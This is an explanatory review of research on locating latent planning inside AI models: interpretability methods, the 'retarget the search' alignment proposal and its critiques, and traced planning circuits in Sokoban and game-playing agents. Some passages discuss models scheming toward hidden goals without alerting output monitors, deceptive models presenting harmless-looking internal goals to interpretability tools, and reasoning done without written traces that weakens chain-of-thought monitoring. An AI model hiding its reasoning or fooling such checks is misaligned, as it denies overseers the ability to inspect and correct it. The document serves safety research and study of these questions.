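# Locating planning inside AI models as a target for safety interventions

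## What planning inside a model is, and what it means to locate it

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. This procedure doesn't require it to decide in advance where a sentence is going. But some models carry information about a later word, move or answer before any of their output shows it, and that information affects what they write in the meantime. Researchers call this latent planning because the plan exists only in the numbers the model computes along the way, not in text that a person could read. Most people who study it work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

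Planning inside models matters for AI safety because much of the oversight of models relies on what they write. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) warn in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that latent planning could let a model scheme, or work towards a secret goal, without alerting anyone who monitors its output. If researchers could find where a plan is located inside the model, they might be able to read or change it there. How realistic this is depends on what it means for a plan to have a location and what evidence would establish it. Both questions require a rough understanding of how a model works.

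### How a transformer produces text

Today's main language models, including OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) closely studies Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

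Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this machinery in terms that later work has largely adopted. At each token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. A layer has two parts: an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. With x for the residual stream as it enters a layer, and leaving out some rescaling steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as:

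x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Since the layers only add to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can also talk about a single component's contribution and remove it.

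The attention block consists of many attention heads that work in parallel. Each head copies information from one token position to another. For the token at position i, a head computes a weight A_ij for every position j up to and including i, and then adds the following to the stream:

output at i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

The attention weights A determine which positions the head copies from, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what it copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, so a head can keep copying the same kind of information while the position it copies from changes with the text.

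Attention heads cannot read from later positions. A word that the model has not yet written cannot influence anything, but a representation of that word can, if the model computes one at an earlier position from the text so far. Heads at later positions can then copy from it. Another arrangement takes less computation and may produce identical text. In this arrangement, the heads return to the original clue in the prompt each time, and the model works out the consequence only when needed. A search for the location of a plan has to distinguish between these two arrangements, which is impossible from the model's output alone.

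### Forward planning and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen call something latent planning only if it meets two conditions. The first is forward planning, in which the model has an internal representation of a token or concept that causes it to produce that token or concept later than the next token. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write a context that the later word fits. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" must first write "an", which is correct only because of the word after it. Hanna and Ameisen report backward planning of this kind in models from the Qwen-3 family, where a representation of "accountant" is part of what makes the model write "an".

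Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use the same two terms a little differently. For them, forward planning is the creation of a representation at an earlier position that encodes properties of later tokens, and backward planning is the use of that representation in generating the tokens between. They call planning "successful" if it also meets a causal test, which requires that the representation bring about the goal word and that the intermediate tokens make that word more likely. A researcher can establish forward planning in their looser sense by reading the model's internal state, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires an experiment. Anyone who hopes to intervene on a plan needs the causal definition, because changing a representation won't affect the model's output unless the representation helps cause that output.

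The alternative to planning is improvisation. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) defines it using the example of a rhymed couplet. An improvising model writes the second line token by token and picks a rhyming word only when it reaches the last position, though the finished line may rhyme just as well as a planned one.

### Why reading a future word is not enough

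The cheapest way to look for a plan is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input and predicts some piece of information from it. Ma and Rui use the standard linear form:

prediction = softmax(W·h + b)

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and one position, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to make the prediction match the model's later word as often as possible. If the probe also does well on examples it wasn't trained on, h contains information about the later word in an easily readable form.

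Hanna and Ameisen argue that this does not amount to a plan. In one of their examples, a model only ever prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the next several numbers from the model's state at "4", even though the model only needs to add two to the last number. Their other example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as early as the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning. But the representation of "Austin" probably doesn't affect the choice of "is", which anyone could predict without knowing the capital, so the model is probably not working backwards from the goal.

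They also tested this experimentally. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. From the state at the last token of the prompt, a probe could predict fairly well which of four common animals was coming. For Llama-3-8B, it had an F1 score between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect, at every layer but the first. Then they overwrote the state at that token, in all layers at once, with the state from a different prompt that had led to a different animal. If the information the probe read had been driving the choice, the second animal should have appeared. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and usually the original animal did not change. The rest of the prompt stayed in place, so the model could have derived the animal from there. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the choice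 is fixed at the last token, where the probe had found the information.

Ma and Rui point out that if attention heads at the end of a line of verse attend strongly to the rhyme word, the state there will contain information about the rhyme whether or not any later computation uses it. Probes can also score well by memorising labels or picking up quirks of the training examples. A comparison with ordinary text removes some of these worries. When Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,200 passages of general text, accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess from word frequencies. A strong signal at that distance in a special task is therefore informative. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by 29 researchers, conclude that probes should be used only to generate hypotheses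 about which parts of a network matter. They add that a probe can find only concepts that someone thought to look for.

### Tools that intervene

To show that a representation affects a model's output, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. The main technique is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Researchers first run the model on a similar prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save its internal states. Then they run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace one state, such as the output of the MLP in layer 10, with the corresponding saved state. If the probability of "Paris" rises, that state carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the difference between the two prompts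 matters.

The map depends on the pair of prompts. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would show where the model tracks the language, and patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" would show what determines which fact the model retrieves. Patching does not reveal components that respond the same way to both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a result holds only for the kind of prompts used to get it.

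The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a state from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the working one tests whether it is necessary. If two heads each carry the plan and either is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only the necessity test would miss both. If the model needs both heads together, the sufficiency test misses them. Real models contain backup heads, which become active when researchers disable the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backups compensate for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important component can look minor.

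Ma and Rui define a planning site as a position and layer where patching in the state from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output towards that rhyme. As controls, they patched in a vector of zeros and a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither produced the other rhyme, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect. They do not rule out that a patched state affects the output only because it was inserted, at a point the model would not normally use.

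Ablation is less precise than patching. It removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero and sometimes by replacing it with its average over many inputs. If the behaviour breaks, it depended on that component. Ablation cannot show which information mattered, because it removes everything the component carried, including the language of the sentence as well as the landmark. It also tends to put the network into states that never occur in normal use, which may themselves cause the damage. Backup heads make these results harder to interpret too.

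Steering adds something instead of overwriting. A common recipe collects internal states from many prompts of kind s and many of kind t, for example lines that end in one rhyme sound and lines that end in another, and takes the difference between the averages:

v = mean(h for prompts of kind t) − mean(h for prompts of kind s)

During a new run on a prompt of kind s, the researcher adds α·v to the residual stream, with α setting the strength. Maar and colleagues add the vector at a single token, with a strength of 1.5, and let the model write the rest without intervention. They treat the outcome as causal evidence because, if the early position held no representation that mattered for the later word, changing it would not shift that word in a predictable direction. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to individual prompts, but it requires more data. In Ma and Rui's experiments, the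 vectors took 1,000 runs to compute, while patching used five pairs of prompts with 20 samples for each setting. Steering is also limited as a way to locate something, because the place where it has the largest effect need not be the place the model relies on when nobody steers it. Maar and colleagues choose their location by that effect, trying all the layers and candidate positions and keeping the combination where it is largest.

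All these methods handle whole states or whole components, and both mix many concepts together. Sparse features are an attempt to separate them. Hanna and Ameisen use transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a single MLP. From the MLP's input h, a transcoder computes a much longer vector z, and from z it predicts the MLP's output:

z = f(W_enc·h + b_enc)

predicted output = W_dec·z + b_dec

Training keeps nearly all entries of z at zero on any given input, with the aim that each entry, or feature, should respond to one concept. The transcoders for Qwen-3 have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and at the words it makes more likely. They can then switch it off by setting its entry to zero, or amplify it, and see whether the model behaves as the label predicts. (Sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a state instead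 of predicting an MLP's output, serve the same purpose.)

Researchers can connect such features into a circuit, a graph that runs from the input tokens through the features to the output, with each edge giving the direct effect of one node on the next. To calculate the edges, the method replaces every MLP with its transcoder, adds back the transcoder's error as a separate term, and holds the attention weights A fixed. What remains is linear, so the effects are exact, but only for that input. Because A is fixed, the graph cannot explain why a head attended to one position and not another. The error terms can be large. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model performed like one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features' labels are also human guesses until an intervention confirms them.

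Nainani and colleagues combine reading and intervening into one test, which they apply to a single feature at a given layer and position. The words the feature most promotes must include a future word in the output. Subtracting the feature must then change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the future word, and remove that word from the output. One feature passed this test in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, as it wrote code to sort a list by the second element of each item. While the model was predicting a comma, the feature already promoted the "1" that would later select the second element. With the feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead, the "1" never appeared, and the program failed its check.

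The test gives a verdict of "can't say" when the future word is already in the prompt or when the intervention makes the output nonsensical. It is still looser than Hanna and Ameisen's definition of backward planning, because suppressing almost any important feature will change the next few words, and that change does not show that the original words were leading up to the goal.

### Detected, located, changed

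"We found the plan" can mean three different things. Detection means that a plan exists, or that someone can read it from the model. Localisation means identifying the part of the model that forms, holds or uses the plan. Control means that intervening there changes the behaviour as intended. Zhang and colleagues, who survey more than 200 papers, separate localising as diagnosis from steering as treatment. They define localising as finding the components that cause a behaviour, but they also list probing as a localising method, and the evidence from probes does not support that classification.

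*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. A full probe distinguished spatial problems from symbolic ones about equally well across the layers, so its scores didn't indicate a location. A narrower probe, restricted to one direction in the internal state, worked throughout layers 0 to 15. Intervening along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5, but the probe scores did not single out that layer. Probes can also miss a location altogether. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle layers where the count was hard to read from certain image patches, but replacing the activations there changed the answer. In the final layers, the count was easy to read from the same patches, but replacing their activations had almost no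 effect.

Even a correct answer to "where?" may be less specific than it sounds, because the word has several senses.

| Sense of "where" | What it picks out | What one can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Token position | The point in the text whose internal state carries the plan | Replace or steer the state at that token |
| Layer | How far the computation has run at that point | Choose the depth at which to intervene |
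| Component | An attention head, an MLP or a single neuron | Ablate it or patch its output |
| Direction or feature | A pattern across many numbers that stands for one concept | Add, subtract or amplify it |
| Weights | The learned parameters, the same for every input | Edit the model permanently |
| Moment in written reasoning | The sentence after which the answer no longer changes | Cut or rewrite the text from there |

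Finding the answer for one row of the table does not give the answers for the others. Ma and Rui traced a rhyme in Gemma-3-27B to the line break, then to a range of layers and finally to five attention heads. That is unusually complete, but they did not identify which weights to edit. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that some of these units are natural ones, because single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things and a representation may spread over several layers. They also point out that features describe the states passing through a network, not the mechanism in the weights that transforms those states. A position and a layer can be enough to block a plan during one run, but a lasting repair requires knowing which weights to edit.

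Control is a further step that can fail even when detection or location succeeds. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a readable signal in a Gemma model for whether a gain or loss had been realised or existed only on paper, but steering along that signal's direction did not reliably change the model's choices about risk. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected false statements in models of several architectures and sizes, but steering along the probes' directions corrected none of them. Both studies started from a probe, so the failures might be due to the lack of a causal location. That explanation fits *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) less well, because it located its site with a causal method, transplanting internal states. It then tried to use the site to bring out a capacity that the model had but did not show in its behaviour, and failed by criteria set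 in advance.

None of these three studies is about planning, and steering can fail for more than one reason. The intervention may have used the wrong direction at the right site, or another part of the model may have compensated. *Detection Without Correction* leaves open whether another intervention, such as patching or manipulating sparse features, would reveal a point of control that its probes missed.

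## The proposal to find a model's search process and give it a new goal

Much of the hope that locating a model's planner could help with safety goes back to John Wentworth's short blog post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Wentworth argued that researchers with very good tools for reading a model's internals could align it directly by finding the part that plans and giving it a different goal. He called this "Just Retarget the Search". Other alignment proposals of the time relied on elaborate training schemes, and their proponents often added that good interpretability tools would make the schemes work better. In Wentworth's view, anyone with such tools could skip the schemes.

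The proposal makes two assumptions. The first is that the model has an internal concept of something people would be content for it to pursue, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to be corrected). Wentworth bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that humans and AI systems will arrive at many of the same concepts, such as "tree", because those concepts are useful summaries of the world for both. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the model, which takes a goal as an input, looks for a plan that achieves it, and could be given a different goal just as easily. Wentworth takes this from *Risks From Learned Optimization*, which argued that training can produce a model that is itself an optimiser, with a goal that may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

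In simple notation, a search process of this kind computes:

plan = the p in C(s) with the highest V(p, g)

Here s is the situation, C(s) is the set of plans the model searches over, g is the goal, and V estimates how well a plan serves the goal. Retargeting replaces g and leaves the rest unchanged.

In Wentworth's procedure, researchers identify the model's concept of the desired target, find the search process, and then direct the search towards that concept, either by rewiring the model or by setting the search's input state directly. He thought the model might not have the right concept ready-made, so researchers might have to compose the target in the model's "internal concept-language". He also thought they might have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, to keep a misaligned system from emerging first.

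Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that would be good to pursue, from inner alignment, which is getting the system to pursue it. If both assumptions hold, retargeting solves inner alignment completely, because someone sets the goal by hand, but it doesn't help with outer alignment. Wentworth considered the scheme too fragile for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic, and offered it as a baseline for thinking about the problems that remain.

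### Why detection would not be enough

Wentworth's last step requires writing a new goal into the place where the search process reads its goal, but a probe that detects the goal may find it somewhere else. For example, a model that is trying to delete a file may represent the deletion where it interprets the user's request, where it predicts the consequences, and where it composes an explanation. Editing the representation used for the explanation would change only what the model tells the user.

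Planners also tend to break a goal into subgoals and run the same search on each. If someone overwrote a subgoal, the model might get one subtask wrong and then return to its original goal. In the discussion under the post, Wentworth said he wanted to retarget only the "outermost call" of the search and leave the model free to set subgoals that serve the new target. A researcher would therefore have to distinguish the overall goal from the current subgoal, even though the same component may process both.

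Researchers could set the search's input by finding the internal state that carries the goal and changing it in every run. They could also rewire the model by finding and changing the weights that connect the goal to the search.

Detecting a model's search process and reading its goal would have some value even if researchers couldn't edit that goal. One commenter suggested that researchers could restart training with different settings whenever the goal was wrong, and repeat this until it was right. They might not have to finish each training run, since the search process and its goal could settle earlier. This is slower than editing a finished model. It also requires a reliable way to read the goal, because retraining until the reading looks good could select for a model whose goal the tool misreads.

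### Whether there is one search to retarget

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, called the proposal an interesting baseline but doubted that the systems that matter would contain a retargetable search. He thought the proposal relied on a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and that the arguments for that claim were weak. He also argued that search takes a lot of computation compared with heuristics, the shortcuts a system learns for a particular kind of problem. Training favors efficiency, and no model can consider 10^100 plans and pick the best. It might consider ten, or a million, but then generating good candidates matters more than choosing among them. In the notation above, a new g helps little if C(s) contains only plans that suited the old one.

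The researcher Mark Xu made a related argument using the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish searches through possible moves, and that search could in principle serve any goal, but it is fast because it relies on specialised knowledge of which positions tend to win. If its goal were changed to maximising the number of pawns it ever has, its estimates of winning chances would be useless for guiding the search, and its tables of solved endgames would need recomputing. Xu expected such heuristics to multiply a system's speed, not just add a little to it. He compared the difference to that between quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, and shuffling a list at random until it is in order. On this view, a retargeted model would be much worse at planning for its new goal until it had learned new heuristics. A concept of human values would not by itself enable it to estimate how an action affects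 them in the long run.

Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal. A program looking for a path through a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide. The same heuristic works for any two points in the maze, and dropping some of a problem's constraints is a general way to generate many such heuristics automatically. He accepted that most tasks push a system to specialise, but said that highly specialised systems would not be the general AI from which he expected most of the extreme risk.

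The exchange narrowed the disagreement between Shah and Wentworth. Shah had pictured two designs. In the first, the whole system is a single search with a fixed goal, and he saw no reason why training would keep that search general when it could build in shortcuts for the one goal. In the second, the system formulates subgoals and passes them to a search subroutine. The difficult part of aligning this system would be aligning the part that formulates subgoals, which retargeting the subroutine would not change. Shah asked why training had not already replaced that part with a fixed goal, if a fixed goal would work. Wentworth answered that training would keep the search general because a model benefits from being able to call it on new subproblems, and that many of the subgoals are formulated inside the search. Shah then called this design plausible and said he saw no very strong reason why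 retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role.

Shah also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human's search, even with full knowledge of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth thought it basically possible, because people already accept quite arbitrary assignments, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, and work out how to do them. He granted that someone whose search had one permanent target would be very unlike a normal person. But this is weaker evidence than Wentworth needs, because people could plan for many goals using a large collection of learned routines, without a separate component that holds the goal.

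A loss of efficiency matters more for some uses of retargeting than for others. One participant expected that researchers with good enough tools could retarget all the relevant AIs, which would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. Xu replied that even moderate competition would matter, because he imagined a gap as large as the one between modern neural networks and an older machine-learning method. Some loss of skill may be acceptable if the aim is only to stop a deployed model from pursuing a harmful plan, although an agent that plans badly for a good goal can still do damage.

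### A target the model only roughly understands

Even if a search accepts new goals, the concept used as the new goal may be too vague to guide it. Models learn a concept only as precisely as their training requires. A concept of "what the user intends" could be precise enough for predicting text or answering questions but still leave many unusual cases undecided. A model retargeted to this concept might behave well at first, but as it learned more, it could refine the concept in any of several directions, and the original edit would not determine which.

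Researchers cannot remove this problem by specifying the target precisely, because they can only write it in concepts the model already has. Another commenter noted that a capable system would reach the edges of its concepts both by learning new things and by considering inventive plans that would take the world outside familiar conditions. Search makes the second more likely, because it looks for whatever scores highest and may find cases where the concept gives a high score for the wrong reason.

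Wentworth anticipated part of this. He guessed that user intention would be easier to express in a model's concepts than human values, and said it would take a lot of experimental work to find out which targets can be expressed. He also wanted the model to handle changes in its picture of the world well, since otherwise the target might stop making sense. Another remedy is to include the desired target in the training signal throughout, so that the model's understanding of it improves as its abilities grow. But this requires developers to specify the target well enough to train on it, and a poor proxy would bring back the risk of the model learning the wrong goal.

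### Partial tools and deceptive models

Shah preferred the more complicated schemes partly because they can use imperfect tools. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Even if interpretability tools could show only that certain neurons were active, a debater could use that to point out that its opponent was thinking about making a pathogen. A clue like that doesn't help with retargeting, which requires knowing where the model's search reads its goal, not just roughly what the model is thinking about. Wentworth agreed that the disagreement depended on this difference and on whether a retargetable search exists.

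His general defence was that a failure of either assumption would hurt rival schemes too. If models don't share human concepts, for instance, interpretability as a whole may fail. And if dangerous intelligence requires general search, a model without it may not be very dangerous. The second argument depends on a large "if", because a model with many well-developed heuristics could also cause serious harm. Neither argument answers Shah's complaint about partial tools, which is the more pressing one today, given how incomplete circuits and features still are. (Some researchers also hold that auditing a model for dangerous behaviour requires no full account of its mechanism.)

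A deceptive model might arrange its internal states so that interpretability tools show a harmless goal, and researchers would then leave the real one in place. One proposed answer is to run the tools continuously from the start of training, to find a bad goal before the model is competent enough to conceal it. This would take a great deal of computation, and it assumes that the goal becomes readable before the model develops the ability to disguise it. Researchers can partially check a reading by overwriting the supposed goal. If the model's behaviour does not change, the reading was wrong or incomplete.

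### A small test in a survival game

Thomas Bush's *Searching for Goals* tried the idea on a small agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent must survive, fight monsters, gather resources and craft tools, and it earns rewards for increasingly difficult achievements. Bush chose the game because it might encourage long-range reasoning that could serve different goals. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps. It has no built-in planner, so any search process would have had to emerge from training, as one did in a network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban.

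Bush first looked for goals in the agent's internal states. Linear probes on these states predicted several possible goals with high accuracy, but so did probes given only the game's raw observation. The agent's surroundings and inventory often make it clear what it should do next, so a probe can predict the goal without detecting anything the agent has computed. Bush then added the probes' directions to the agent's internal state, and the agent did not switch to other goals. Bush concluded that the agent does not explicitly represent these goals. The probe results alone cannot establish this, because the two kinds of probe would also score equally well if the agent computed a goal from the observation and stored it. The failed steering supports the conclusion, but only for the goals and directions Bush tried.

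Changing the weights was more successful. Bush trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, rewarding each copy for one thing, such as killing cows, crafting torches or building bridges across water. A penalty kept changes to the weights small. Bush then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to perform as well as the fully retrained copy over 1,000 episodes for each goal.

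This looks like a localised goal, but the penalty favoured small changes during retraining, so it may have helped to produce the compact set of weights that Bush found. Bush also located the weights by first training the agent on the new goal, whereas Wentworth's proposal would connect an existing search to an existing concept without training the behaviour separately. The weights also seem to belong to particular goals, so the method offers no obvious way to give the agent an arbitrary new one.

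Bush suggests that the transplanted weights strengthen the agent's immediate reactions. Weights from an agent retrained to gather coal, for example, may make the agent more likely to act on its existing coal-gathering habits. On this reading, the agent has goal-conditioned reflexes that are at least partly retargetable, but no long-range reasoning that could be redirected to another goal. Bush calls the weight results inconclusive on whether the agent has goal information that can be used to control it. Results from one small agent cannot establish what larger models contain, and Bush notes that language models may have learned goals covering almost anything people would want to retarget them towards. Still, the experiment is a concrete example of a possibility Xu and Shah had raised, that changing what an agent pursues may not involve finding a general search.

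An earlier experiment on representations was more encouraging. As Bush recounts, Mini and colleagues (2023) found that a maze-solving agent had an internal feature that tracked the true goal only imperfectly, and that intervening on this feature changed the agent's behaviour. Researchers can therefore sometimes redirect an agent through its internal state, but the result does not show that the agent has a general search process that would accept any goal.

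### Reasoning that leaves no written trace

The debate over retargeting began with hypothetical systems. A more immediate reason to look inside models is that they need to write down less of their reasoning. Developers often use one AI system to check another's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering. This works best when hard problems force a model to reason in writing. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can complete a long enough sequence of dependent steps only by writing tokens and reading them back in. If a model can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything, its text can contain less of what a monitor needs to check.

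The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems that previously tested models could solve would take such a student an estimated six minutes.

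Ordinary improvements in models seem to drive part of this trend. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model predicts text more accurately (has lower perplexity). Some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Better prediction is a central aim of the first stage of training, so developers are unlikely to avoid this effect by accident. Wang and colleagues call the ability to reason without writing an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, since a model that can leave out its reasoning may still write it down.

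These findings strengthen the case for tools that read and change a model's internal computation, but they do little to support Wentworth's assumption about search. A model can solve a difficult equation without writing anything down, through a long series of learned steps that never compare plans or use a goal that someone could replace.

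## Two game-playing networks whose planning has been traced: Sokoban and chess

The Craftax agent showed no clear sign of long-range planning. Researchers have found much better evidence in two other game-playing networks, one for the puzzle game Sokoban and one for chess. Games suit this work because their fixed rules let researchers define a planned move and check whether an edit to the network changed it.

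### A network that plays better when it waits

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies usually have four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 playable area.

The Sokoban network is a DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has about 1.3 million parameters and no built-in model of the game or search procedure. It learned by trial and error, with a reward for each box placed on a target, a larger reward for solving the level, and a small penalty for every step.

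Unlike a transformer, the DRC is recurrent, which means that it carries an internal state from one step of the game to the next. This state has the same layout as the board. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. A layer updates a square with kernels, small grids of weights that combine the numbers at that square with those at its eight neighbours. The same kernels apply everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each of these runs is a tick. Leaving out some details, a layer computes the following at every square:

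c_new = f · c_old + i · j

h = o · tanh(c_new)

Here c is the layer's memory and h is the hidden state it passes on. The layer computes f, i, j and o by applying its kernels to the board, the hidden state of the layer below, and its own previous hidden state.

The first evidence of planning came from behaviour. Researchers can give the network "thinking steps", in which it receives the starting position again and the moves it chooses have no effect. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that six thinking steps raised the share of levels the network solved by 4.7 percentage points. In levels that it could solve only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

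The agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of the early cycles, so it seems to have learned to walk in circles to get more computation before it pushes a box. None of this proves that the network contains a plan, since some other learned mechanism could also benefit from more time.

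### Reading a route and forcing a detour

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself in a DRC they had trained. They guessed that the network would represent its plan square by square, so they trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held at that square. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board, a comparison that the Craftax probes failed.

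The probes' predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues followed these arrows from tick to tick and saw routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that turned out to be blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. Giving the network five thinking steps made the arrows more accurate. During training, the network began to benefit from thinking steps at about the time these representations became readable.

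To test whether the network uses the routes, they built levels with a short route and a long route, and tried to make the agent take the long one. They steered it with the probes' vectors, adding the "never" vector along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Across 200 levels of each type, interventions in the third layer made the agent walk the long route 98.8% of the time and push a box along it 80.6% of the time. With random vectors of similar size, the success rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

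Probes read the plan about equally well in all three layers, but the success rate for redirecting a box rose from 56.2% in the first layer to 80.6% in the third. The first-layer result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because random vectors redirected the box 31.5% of the time there.

These were simple, handmade levels. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on hard levels from a standard collection, with a more careful edit. For a probe with weights p, they made the smallest change to the state h that brought the probe's score up to a chosen strength α:

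h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p·h)

Using the probe for box directions made the box move as intended in 49.3% of cases. Using the probe for agent directions worked in only 7.1% of cases, although that probe predicted the agent's path fairly well (an F1 score of 72.3 out of 100, against 86.4 for boxes).

Many redirected plans also didn't last. When the researchers stopped steering the network toward a worse route, it usually worked out a better one and followed it. They suspect this happens partly because they edited only the square where the box or agent stood, which left information about the old plan elsewhere on the board. A planner can recover from a changed route if its goal is intact, as it can from an overwritten subgoal.

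### How the network builds a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of the DRC by hand and found that many directly represent future moves. If a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box to the right when it reaches that square.

They call 59 of the channels path channels. Twenty of these hold box movements, ten hold agent movements and 29 combine several directions. The remaining 37 channels hold mostly short-lived information, such as the next action, or things like target positions. These 37 include 21 whose meaning they could not work out.

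To test the division, the researchers erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. The channel could still respond to the board but could no longer store a plan. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To control for the difference in group size, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Most of the long-term plan therefore depends on the path channels, though the 10.5% drop from erasing the other channels is not negligible.

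The network's weights show how a plan forms in these channels. Some kernels respond to the board and start fragments of a path by placing small amounts of activation next to boxes, targets and the agent. Extension kernels then lengthen these fragments. The forward kernel for "right", for example, takes activation at one square and adds some to the square on its right, where a box would be after that push. The backward kernel works from the target towards squares a box could have come from. Since a kernel reaches only neighbouring squares, a path grows by one square each time the kernel is applied.

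Separate kernels handle turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller than those for straight lines, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it. Together, the extension kernels amount to part of a model of the game, because they encode where each push leads.

Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop a path from running through them. The extension kernels spread negative values along a path just as they spread positive ones, so a dead end weakens the steps that led to it. In one 20 by 20 level, a path growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction and hit a wall. Negative values then spread back along the path and weakened the choice at the junction, and a path in another direction replaced it. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values near the wall to be positive, the network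 kept the original path and planned to push the box through the wall.

They repeated this on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, which hold moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead, and in 48.9% of cases for short-term channels, which cover about the next ten steps. Negative values also have other uses in the short-term channels, including in a competition between paths.

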